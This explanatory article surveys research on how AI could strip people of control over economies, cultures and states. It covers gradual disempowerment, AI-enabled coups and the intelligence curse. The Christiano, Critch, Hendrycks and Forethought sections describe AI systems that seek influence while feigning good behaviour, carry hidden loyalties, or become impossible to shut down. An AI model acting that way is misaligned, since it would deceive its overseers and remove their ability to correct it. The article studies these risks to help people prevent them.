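# Loss of human control over the economy, culture and politics as a risk from AI

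## What losing control of an economy, a culture or a state would mean

Some researchers consider loss of human control over the economy, culture and politics a risk of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People influence these parts of life partly through their decisions, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because little would run without their work, taxes and obedience. AI could weaken both kinds of influence if machines took over the roles that give people power in society, or if a small group used machines to rule everyone else. Most of the literature consists of forecasts, because no economy, culture or state has ever run without people.

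### Two kinds of control

A societal system is a large structure, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people shape by their actions and that shapes their lives in return. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "alignment" to such systems. Engineers normally use the word for the degree to which an AI does what people want. An economy or a government can also be aligned to the extent that it does what people want, and misaligned to the extent that it does not. This is a modest standard, because a system can meet it fairly well and still be unjust. The paper does not claim that present societies are just.

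Explicit control is deliberate steering. Someone who stops buying a brand of coffee because the company mistreats its growers exercises explicit control, as does a voter, a striker or a regulator. Implicit control is harder to notice because nobody sets out to exercise it. The same coffee drinker can get a cup in the morning because growers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the drinker has wages to spend. The coffee trade serves its customers because it depends on human labour and human money. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

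States and cultures are also subject to both explicit and implicit control. Citizens control a state explicitly by voting. They also control it implicitly, because a government needs most taxpayers to comply, and even a dictatorship needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Teachers and critics shape culture deliberately. People also control culture implicitly, because a belief or custom survives only while people hold or practise it, so one that ruins its community tends to disappear along with it. This is a weak safeguard, since ideologies have lasted long enough to drive people to genocide.

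Disempowerment here means that people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any way that matters. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues imagine both for the economy, culture and the state, roughly as follows.

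| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on dividends or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions | Output grows, but AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in a corner of a culture that AI systems mostly produce and curate | People can neither follow the culture around them nor resist its manipulation |
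| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out policies that voters and politicians barely understand | The state ignores people's interests, and they have no means of protest or revolt |

Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural case to the situation of many Indigenous artists in North America today, who have better tools and wider distribution than their predecessors had, yet whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. Relative disempowerment could therefore seem good for a long time, with rising output, cheap goods and less crime. They concede that the cultural version is not obviously bad in itself, but worry that people would have little means of correcting it if it turned bad.

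### Why a loss of control can be an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can meet the second condition even if nobody dies, but the loss must be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as a horror that humanity could endure, because recovery would remain possible. The same empire would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity could never escape it.

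*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risks into four classes. The first two are extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. The third is subsequent ruination, in which a good start goes irreversibly wrong. The fourth, flawed realization, is the most relevant here. In this class, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had and that nobody can feasibly put right.

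Bostrom ranks such an outcome near extinction because of how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 (ten million billion) human lives of normal length. Extinction would prevent those lives, and a permanent arrangement that removed most of their value would be a comparable loss, even if the generation that entered it suffered no sudden harm. This comparison assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up, which some moral theories deny. Bostrom argues that several other ethical outlooks also support preventing existential catastrophes, though the priority they give to it may differ.

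In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar classification by asking what kind of future humanity might get stuck in. It could be a world without people, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization stands but has little or no value. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a global totalitarian regime which people could never escape would be such a dystopia. In the same interview, he pointed to chimpanzees, which are intelligent and still exist, but whose future depends on human decisions. The future of humans might come to depend on AI in a similar way.

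These definitions do not settle whether a comfortable loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues say that it would, even if living standards never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. But a world of long and pleasant lives under AI management does not obviously have "little or no value", so one could reasonably deny that it is a dystopia in Ord's sense. Bostrom concedes that what counts as flawed realization is partly a value judgement. He also uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by machine minds need not be a catastrophe on his definition. It would be one if, for instance, the machines had no conscious experience and nobody was left to enjoy the wealth they produced.

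Another argument for keeping control, possibly a better one, starts from Bostrom's point that people may not yet know what a good future would consist of. If they don't, the ability to learn and change direction is worth preserving for its own sake. This argument requires showing only that people might find an AI-run world bad and be unable to change it, not that such a world would be bad.

A loss of control that was not an existential risk could still matter by making other catastrophes more likely or worse. Ord calls something that does this a "risk factor", and told Fitch that mass unemployment caused by AI might be one. Governments unable to support citizens who had lost their wages might turn to extreme policies, and societies under that strain would cope less well with other dangers.

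### Three routes to the same loss

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against the will of the people who run them and without any human intending it. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, people ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to solve a mathematical problem. It converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine is pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly, and it harms people because they are in the way.

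Under power concentration, humans remain in charge, but a few of them gain control at the expense of everyone else, usually intentionally. The starkest version is an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power illegitimately and use AI in place of the human supporters they would once have needed. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats power concentration separately from the passing of power to AI systems. Hadshar acknowledges that power is already unevenly spread, with almost 6 billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. But no single company earns as much as 1% of world output, and Hadshar's concern is a concentration of power far beyond any that exists now.

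In gradual disempowerment, people lose explicit and implicit control step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. AI systems would make most of the decisions, but perhaps no single system or person would govern the whole, making it unclear who was in control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

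A society could end up in a state that none of its members want. Ord calls this an undesired dystopia, and an entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates it with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. In an imaginary society, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it persists because anyone who disobeys alone is killed. Competition can create a milder version of the same problem, because a firm that keeps its human staff may lose to one that does not, whatever the owners of both would prefer.

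Ord also describes enforced dystopias, which some people want and impose on the rest, and desired dystopias, which most of the inhabitants want. Power concentration could produce the enforced kind. The desired kind might follow a handover, in which people deliberately transfer decision-making authority to AI, if those who chose it misjudged what they were giving up. People disagree about whether a handover would turn out badly.

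Humans might lose control through a combination of routes. A population that had already lost its economic power would find a coup harder to resist, and a ruling clique that used AI to run everything could later lose control itself.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom's 2002 paper already described a version of each route. In one, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a world government. In a third, listed under "whimpers", a slow evolutionary process erodes what people value. Bostrom thought this might take a long time but could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun. Later writing concentrated on sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, still describes sudden takeover as the conventional account.

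In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose control slowly. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and poorly for others. A campaign can test which messages win a vote, but it can't test in the same way whether the vote will help create the society the voter wants. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen this gap by giving ever more powerful tools to companies pursuing profit, police forces pursuing low reported crime, and legislators pursuing the appearance of solving problems. At first these measures would track what people care about, but eventually the easiest way to improve them would be to manipulate customers, suppress complaints and control what the public can see. People could grow richer on paper while their effective control over resources declined, and there might never be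 a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The essay also describes a violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could then set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover. Christiano presented both endings as results of researchers failing to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if each system follows its instructions.

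In 2021 Andrew Critch shifted attention from the machines to the competition between their owners. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* concerns "multipolar" futures, in which many actors hold power instead of one. A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and someone may wander off, but the rest of the group keeps going and still arrives.

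Critch's main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities, until together they need nothing from outside. Workers retire on generous terms and goods become very cheap, which makes harm hard to prove in court. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. By the time people recognise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to basic needs, to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of falling behind, both with the same ending. Critch concludes that correcting one AI system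 or closing one company may not be enough, and that somebody must also reduce the competitive pressure.

Because its author chose the ending, the story shows that such an outcome is coherent, not that it is likely. The story also depends on the companies' real objectives differing from what their owners want. If every firm's software faithfully served its shareholders, it is unclear at which step those shareholders would let their own water supply disappear.

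The historian Yuval Noah Harari approached the subject through culture. In an April 2023 essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he argued that rights, gods and money exist because people tell stories and write laws about them, so anything that masters language gains access to the material institutions are made of. The printing press and radio spread ideas that people had thought of, whereas AI can produce new ones. It can also form what feel like close relationships with people and use them to change their opinions. Harari cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that a company chatbot was sentient. Harari concluded that the human-dominated part of history may be ending. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, including religions (The Christian Post,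 2026).

This argument does not depend on anyone losing a job or any AI disobeying. Its premise about language is easy to accept. The claim that AI will go from writing fluent text to directing a culture is a prediction, and Lemoine's case, though striking, concerns one person.

By 2025 this risk had a name, gradual disempowerment, and people increasingly disagreed about it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a companion to Hadshar's profile, calls the problem potentially very important and acknowledges that people dispute how serious it is and how it relates to alignment. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could lose control without any takeover, while Hadshar worries that a few people might use AI to dominate the rest. Some critics reply that any danger comes from misaligned AI and concentrated power, or that a slow loss of influence is not a distinct existential risk. Others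 expect societies to adapt and resist, and still others would deliberately hand many decisions to AI. They disagree about whether obedient AI can still leave most people powerless, whether people would notice and act together in time, and whether prosperity without much say in events would be a catastrophe. Current evidence bears on narrower questions: how far income and spending still depend on people, whether AI is changing what people believe and value, and whether governments still need their citizens. The answers also affect how this risk ranks against ecological collapse and war.

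## The case that people lose control without any takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which gave the hypothesis its name, came out in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic meeting on AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt by machines to take power. In their scenario, people still lose control because machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role, from office work to companionship.

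### The six claims

The argument runs through six claims. Some of them describe the world as it is, and others are forecasts.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this. The claim is empirical but loose, since "roughly" could cover a lot. History supports the second half: governments have seized property and revoked rights within a few years.
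2. People keep these systems aligned through explicit control and implicit control. Both plainly exist. How much each contributes is an empirical question too, but a hard one, because nobody can compare a society that needs people with one that doesn't.
3. If the systems rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. This is a forecast. The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and take little in tax from their citizens.
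4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively. The existence of such rewards is easy to observe, but AI's effect on them is partly a prediction.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others. This is empirical and not very controversial. Companies already spend money to influence laws.
6. If all the systems become misaligned together, people will end up disempowered, possibly to the point where they can't keep themselves alive. This is a forecast, and calling the result an existential catastrophe adds a value judgement.

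The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. If law, habit or conscience also makes governments and companies behave well, people could keep some control even after their work is no longer needed.

### How each system would stop needing people

In the earlier example of the coffee trade, suppose a café chain replaces its baristas with machines, and later the hauliers automate their lorries and the growers their harvest. Coffee gets cheaper, so at first every drinker gains. But the baristas, drivers and pickers lose their wages, and they can no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike. If the same thing happens in every trade, most people will also have too little money to be worth selling coffee to. Producers will then serve whoever is still spending, which may increasingly mean AI-run firms that want chips, electricity and land.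 Most people could no longer influence producers through a boycott, because they would have no spending to withhold.

The first step depends on how far the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, would fall. The second step, from lost wages to lost spending power, holds only if people have no other income. Critics object that people would still own the companies and collect the profits.

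Many economists doubt that it would fall far. Even if machines were better at everything, both sides could gain from trade as long as people did the work at which their disadvantage was smallest. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepted this in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, but argued that hiring someone has costs besides the wage. Companies would not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because they are unreliable and need looking after, and adults might come to look the same way next to machines. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the wage at which a person was still worth hiring might not cover that person's food. In an office built around the speed of AI systems, a human colleague might even reduce output.

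Duvenaud expects the early part of this process to be pleasant. Goods and services would be cheap, and people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. Trouble would come once growth had made some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, scarce again. An acre that supported a few families could support a very large number of digital minds instead, and a government might see the families as wasteful. Property taxes already work a little like this when they push older people out of houses larger than they need.

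Wiblin wondered why machines would bother to take land from humans when the Earth is such a small part of the solar system. He thought someone would surely have agreed to set land aside for them. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. Monkeys living beside a growing city may be safe if one government decides to protect the forest, but if nobody is in charge of the city's growth, whoever lives next to the trees has a reason to clear a few more. Duvenaud called the loss of property rights one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and conceded that people might go on collecting a small income forever. The coffee example is therefore a better explanation of how people could lose bargaining power than of how they could lose everything.

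A less familiar way for people to lose control is through culture. An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which is a weak safeguard against such ideas. Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that no longer exists and that, by his account, rejected both violence and sex. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and they increasingly exchange text with one another, so an idea could survive and spread among them whether or not it did people any good.

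Duvenaud thinks this safeguard had already weakened before AI, because rich societies can survive bad ideas for longer and a single global culture leaves fewer rivals to replace a failing one. Conversations with AI also give it a way to influence culture. Wiblin estimated that he already spent close to half of his office time interacting with AI. People who once fought over the wording of a Wikipedia article now have a reason to fight over how ChatGPT frames a subject. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises the point that culture has so far had to keep people alive and productive. Without that constraint, culture would be free to become harmful, but it could also stay benign.

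People may begin to lose control even without fully independent machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that unaided workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in those teams let the assistant's values shape what they produce, and the teams win because they are faster, culture could shift toward those values even if every article and film still has a human name on it.

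A state is restrained by taxpayers, soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies, fielded autonomous weapons and processed its paperwork with software would have much less reason to care if they refused. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free and educated people made their countries richer and stronger in war. This is one of several explanations of democracy. If popular movements or moral conviction did much to bring democracy about, rights may be more secure than his account implies.

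Duvenaud warns that citizens could become a nuisance as well as unnecessary. A country can tolerate people who block roads in protest partly because most of them have to be at work the next day. If 30% or 40% of the population had no work, and their whole income depended on persuading the government to give their group more, protest could become constant. Governments might then restrict it in order to survive. Wiblin noticed a tension in this story, in which people lose their political freedom because they have become such effective campaigners, and Duvenaud accepted that description. However, people who can frighten their government still have some power over it.

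Elections could continue while people lost control. Politicians might represent voters better for a while with the help of AI advisers. Voters could keep electing candidates who promised to protect human jobs, and those candidates could keep finding no workable way to do it. Duvenaud pointed out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

### Why firms and governments would adopt AI anyway

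People could prevent this by declining to hand over the work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that difficult, because firms that keep the work with people may lose to competitors that use AI. Professional standards could also change. Duvenaud imagines that once machines perform surgery more safely than humans, letting a human hold the scalpel will seem as reckless as handing it to a child, even in a society where everyone is fond of humans.

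Companies can also expand an AI workforce faster than a human one. Training a doctor or an engineer takes many years, and nobody can copy the result. A company with one capable AI system can run thousands of copies for the price of the computing power, then retrain them all when the job changes. Rules written for human workers add to AI's advantage, because employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety standards, few of which apply to software. Legislators may take longer to close these loopholes than companies take to exploit them.

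The expectation that AI will replace workers can harm them even before AI is able to do their jobs. If people expect AI to do a job soon, fewer students will train for it, and investors will put their money into automation instead of education. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Workers then become less skilled than they would have been, which makes AI look better by comparison. A forecast that humans will become obsolete could therefore help make itself true, even if it was too optimistic about AI when people first believed it.

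Governments face similar pressure from one another. A state that keeps AI out of its army or bureaucracy may fear that a rival will use it. Governments may also hesitate to regulate their AI companies if the industry could move abroad.

A modest advantage might add up, as in this invented example. Firms that delegate their decisions to AI start with 1% of a market, and their size relative to all the other firms grows by 10% a year. After *t* years, the ratio of their size to that of the other firms is 1.1^*t* / 99. They hold half the market when this ratio reaches 1, after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years. With relative growth of 30% a year, this takes about 18 years.

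| Years | Delegating firms' share at 10% relative growth | Share at 30% relative growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% |
| 20 | 6% | 66% |
| 30 | 15% | 96% |
| 40 | 31% | over 99% |
| 50 | 54% | over 99% |

At the lower rate, these firms would have only 6% of the market after twenty years, with most of the change still to come. An observer who checked then might reasonably conclude that delegation was a niche practice.

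The growth rates in the example are made up. The example also assumes that the advantage stays the same for decades, without being removed by an accident, a law or a change in customers' tastes. If something cancelled the advantage after twenty years, the share would stay at 6%. The example further assumes that other firms never copy the delegating ones. If they did, delegation would spread faster than the table shows. Market share is also not the same as control, because the owners of a delegating firm might still be able to overrule its software. The arithmetic shows only that a small, persistent advantage is enough for delegation to spread, even if no firm intends to push people aside.

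Competition is only part of the paper's argument, according to a follow-up by one of its co-authors, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond Douglas, 2025). Readers have tended to treat it as the whole argument. Societies already contain patterns of behaviour that gain influence without anyone planning it, and some would do so even without a rival to beat. Technologies such as certain drugs can also make people harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive edge. A world government strong enough to stop all economic competition might therefore solve only part of the problem. People within it would also still compete, for example by buying votes or flattering whoever was in charge. This broader argument is harder to test than the one about competition, because it is less clear what would count against it.

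### Why one system may not rescue another

If the economy stopped needing people, they might still hope that the state would protect them, or that a humane culture would restrain both the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, partly because these systems can influence one another against human values as easily as in favour of them. Money, for example, can pay for campaigns for or against automation. Its effect depends on who has it, and as companies that rely on AI grow, more of it will belong to organisations that profit from replacing people. Those companies could use it to shape both laws and public opinion, and favourable laws would help them grow further.

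They also expect that fixing the problem in one system would shift the burden to another. Suppose that a government replaces lost wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. People could spend again, but they would depend on the state for all their spending power when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Duvenaud worries that groups would then compete for a fixed pot of public money, so one group's gain would be another's loss, whereas a neighbour's success takes little from people when most of them produce something. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserves support and who counts as a recipient, perhaps by limiting how many children people may have. Duvenaud concedes that people could still cooperate to make the pot larger.

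People hold most of the votes and a great deal of the money today, and they could use both to protect themselves before they lose them. The argument therefore supports the claim that they have limited time to do so. Duvenaud describes a similar situation, in which people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, while AI could eventually make agreements much easier to reach and enforce. The outcome would then depend on whether coordination improved while people still had enough influence to shape the terms of those agreements.

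AI advisers loyal to their users might help, and Duvenaud calls them the biggest reason for hope. They could warn people about a harmful trend early and explain how to vote against it. But people can fail to solve a problem even when everyone sees it. For example, many people can see a war coming while the steps each country takes to protect itself bring it closer. Governments might also deny citizens such advisers. An AI wholly on its user's side would help organise a very effective protest, so officials might keep the full version for themselves and give everyone else a restricted one.

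That reply is weaker than it looks as an account of gradual disempowerment, because a government that deliberately disarms its citizens is concentrating power in human hands. The argument about coordination avoids this problem but assumes that resistance fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything Duvenaud values, at 70% to 80%. The figure covers every route to that outcome, including sudden takeover. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some of their influence gradually and then lose the rest in a coup or to misaligned AI. The estimate also depends heavily on what a person values. Duvenaud said it would drop to 5% or 10% for someone who thought that a world of strange new beings produced by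 open competition was a good outcome.

### Remedies and measurements

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, starting with measurement. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of output that AI produces, counted separately from labour and capital, along with how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how many people form close relationships with it. Political measures could include the complexity of new laws, AI's role in courts and security services, and whether democratic decisions still change what happens.

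*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that it is hard to find a number that tracks loss of control. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may have less control over it, or they may just get more done. One suggested test is to send a human overseer decisions that ought to be rejected and count how many the overseer approves. Another is to ask whether people can predict what a system will do. Someone with a remote control for the universe but no labels on the buttons could change almost anything, but wouldn't know which button to press to get what they wanted.

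Some researchers are trying to build better measures. Deger Turan, a co-author who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index when Wiblin interviewed Duvenaud. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture with four parts:

- *Production* uses the share of people's attention that goes to AI-made work, with a weight for each cultural field.
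- *Selection* uses the share of decisions about what to show people that are subject to meaningful human oversight. To count, the overseer must have the authority to overrule the algorithm and must actually do so often enough.
- *Participation* compares the time people spend socialising with one another and with AI.
- *Diversity* uses Shannon entropy, a quantity that is high when works are spread evenly across many languages, styles and values and zero when they all fall into one category. The score is 1 if AI-made culture is at least as varied as the human culture it is compared with, and it falls towards 0 as AI-made culture becomes more uniform.

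The requirement for recorded overrides addresses some rubber-stamping, though an overseer with a quota could meet it by rejecting decisions at random. The diversity score doesn't measure whether people have a say in their culture, which could be extremely varied and still leave them with none.

The second kind of remedy is to limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax the revenue that AI generates and spend the money on people. Any country that did this alone might fall behind, so Kulveit and colleagues think such limits would need international agreement. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense, but the more a government raises from AI, the less it needs from its citizens,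 so the tax could deepen the dependence that makes people vulnerable.

Douglas calls regulatory red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Douglas also wants developers to build more AI that works alongside people instead of replacing them, and to test how well models work with people. A commenter on the post replied that full automation would follow soon anyway. Douglas agreed that it probably would, but thought the period when a person with an AI outperforms an AI alone was worth prolonging because people could do so much with that time.

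A third group of measures would strengthen human influence. Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative, and AI delegates could speak for individual citizens in negotiations too large or too quick for them to follow. Better forecasting might help people notice a problem in time. Duvenaud and others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, have been trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They can test how much probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940, improve the method until it does well, and then use it with a current model to forecast the 2030s.

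The last and by far the vaguest proposal is research on aligning a whole civilisation. Douglas argues that more democracy would not be enough on its own, because the society people live in shapes what they vote for. Douglas wants a "friendly Leviathan", a collective authority neither too strong nor absent, and a mathematical theory of how it could remain stable. No such theory exists yet, and Douglas's best guess is that people will need help from early, well-aligned AI to develop one. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one, including them, has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

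### A similar argument from national security

In March 2025, two months after that paper appeared, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a similar process. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur. Their paper is mainly about how states should compete over advanced AI, but a short passage on the "erosion of control" describes how people could lose authority through a long series of sensible decisions.

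AI first writes emails and handles routine administration, then supervises departments and runs supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. Each improvement raises the pace of business, so companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. Armed forces can't give up AI either, because an army without it would lose to one that had it. AI systems then have effective control without anyone having seized it.

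Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Kulveit and colleagues about competition and the absence of any dramatic moment, but they give a different reason why the loss would be hard to reverse. They argue that people come to depend on AI too heavily to stop using it. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that governments and companies will no longer need people, and so will have less reason to look after them. The two could easily occur together. But irreversible dependence alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. A society that couldn't switch off its AI might still be governed in its citizens' interests, much as people today depend on electricity but are still free.

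The strategy's remedies fit this danger less well than the others it discusses. Its central proposal is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. A hostile state can attack the data centre of a project that is racing ahead, but it has no comparable target when millions of offices hand over their decisions one at a time. The strategy also urges governments to adopt AI weapons and integrate AI carefully into military command, which could intensify the rivalry that erodes human control.

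## The case that a few people use AI to dominate the rest

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seeking power. Other researchers worry about a president, general or company executive who does seek it, and who could use AI in place of the people whose help every ruler has needed until now. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this worry in detail. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours discusses similar concerns.

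### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on people who might refuse an order. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcaster Daniel Filan that soldiers in a coup rarely want to fight their own colleagues, so most of them will side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore often seize the radio station to convince everyone that they have already won. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others share their preference.

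Running the country after a coup takes much wider cooperation. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. In those countries, Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. But even that leader needs supporters and has to give them a reason to cooperate.

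Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people's reluctance to carry out orders limits how repressive today's dictatorships can be, and that AI would remove this limit. The argument depends only on refusal sometimes working, which history supports. Reluctance has never been a reliable safeguard, though, because many people have obeyed orders to commit atrocities.

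### Three ways AI could remove the need for them

Forethought identifies three things that could make coups easier. All of them require AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. No system could do that when Forethought published its report.

One way a few people could dominate the rest is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a government facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Their designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson isn't confident that the letter of American law would forbid a robot army that simply followed the president's orders, although he thinks it would violate the intention of the Constitution. A president with such an army might not need to shoot anyone. Drones could send protesters home, and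 it would slowly become clear that nobody could enforce a court ruling against the president.

AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to work for an institution while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt this, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and few employees could notice. The loyalty might then pass from one generation of systems to the next until it reached those used by the army. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought says this sort of deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025.

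The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Forethought expects fewer leading developers as costs rise, and fewer people with full access inside each developer as AI replaces researchers. It estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain. An executive or official with sole use of that workforce would have better legal, political and military advice than anyone trying to stop them.

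These dangers make one another worse. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a US government AI project replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. He has it build the same loyalty into every later system, including the army's, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. Like Critch's story about automated companies, this scenario shows only that the steps are consistent with one another.

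### Who might try it

Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A company has the technology from the start, but it would have to hide what it was doing, and a better test invented five years later might reveal the evidence. It would also have to gain control of hundreds of different military systems, many of them built by other contractors, which Davidson told Filan might be impossible. A president could act openly and claim legal authority, so a coup by a president is more plausible than one by a company. Davidson thinks the risk is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed most of the obstacles.

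Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but some have tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. The ranking also supports a ban on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back competitors of Amodei's own company, so readers may want to discount the ranking a little. Amodei's concern is also broader than Forethought's, because it includes governments that already repress their people and could use AI to increase their control without a coup.

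### How it could happen without a plot

Most people could lose their power to a small group even if nobody in that group set out to take it. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that once AI can do people's work, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people. A state builds schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax. A technology company offers free meals and high salaries because it needs engineers who could work elsewhere. If AI brings in the money instead, neither investment pays off.

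Drago and Laine expect companies to hire fewer beginners first, because their work is the easiest to automate, and then to replace more senior staff layer by layer. Wealth would flow to AI developers and to the owners of things AI needs, such as land and energy. Governments would come to rely on taxing those companies. Drago and Laine think that even if parents still wanted human teachers for their children, nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

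Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of bargaining power. In Drago and Laine's version, however, some people probably still control the powerful organisations, at least for a while, but they don't need everyone else.

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a similar share, that would be a sign of the intelligence curse.

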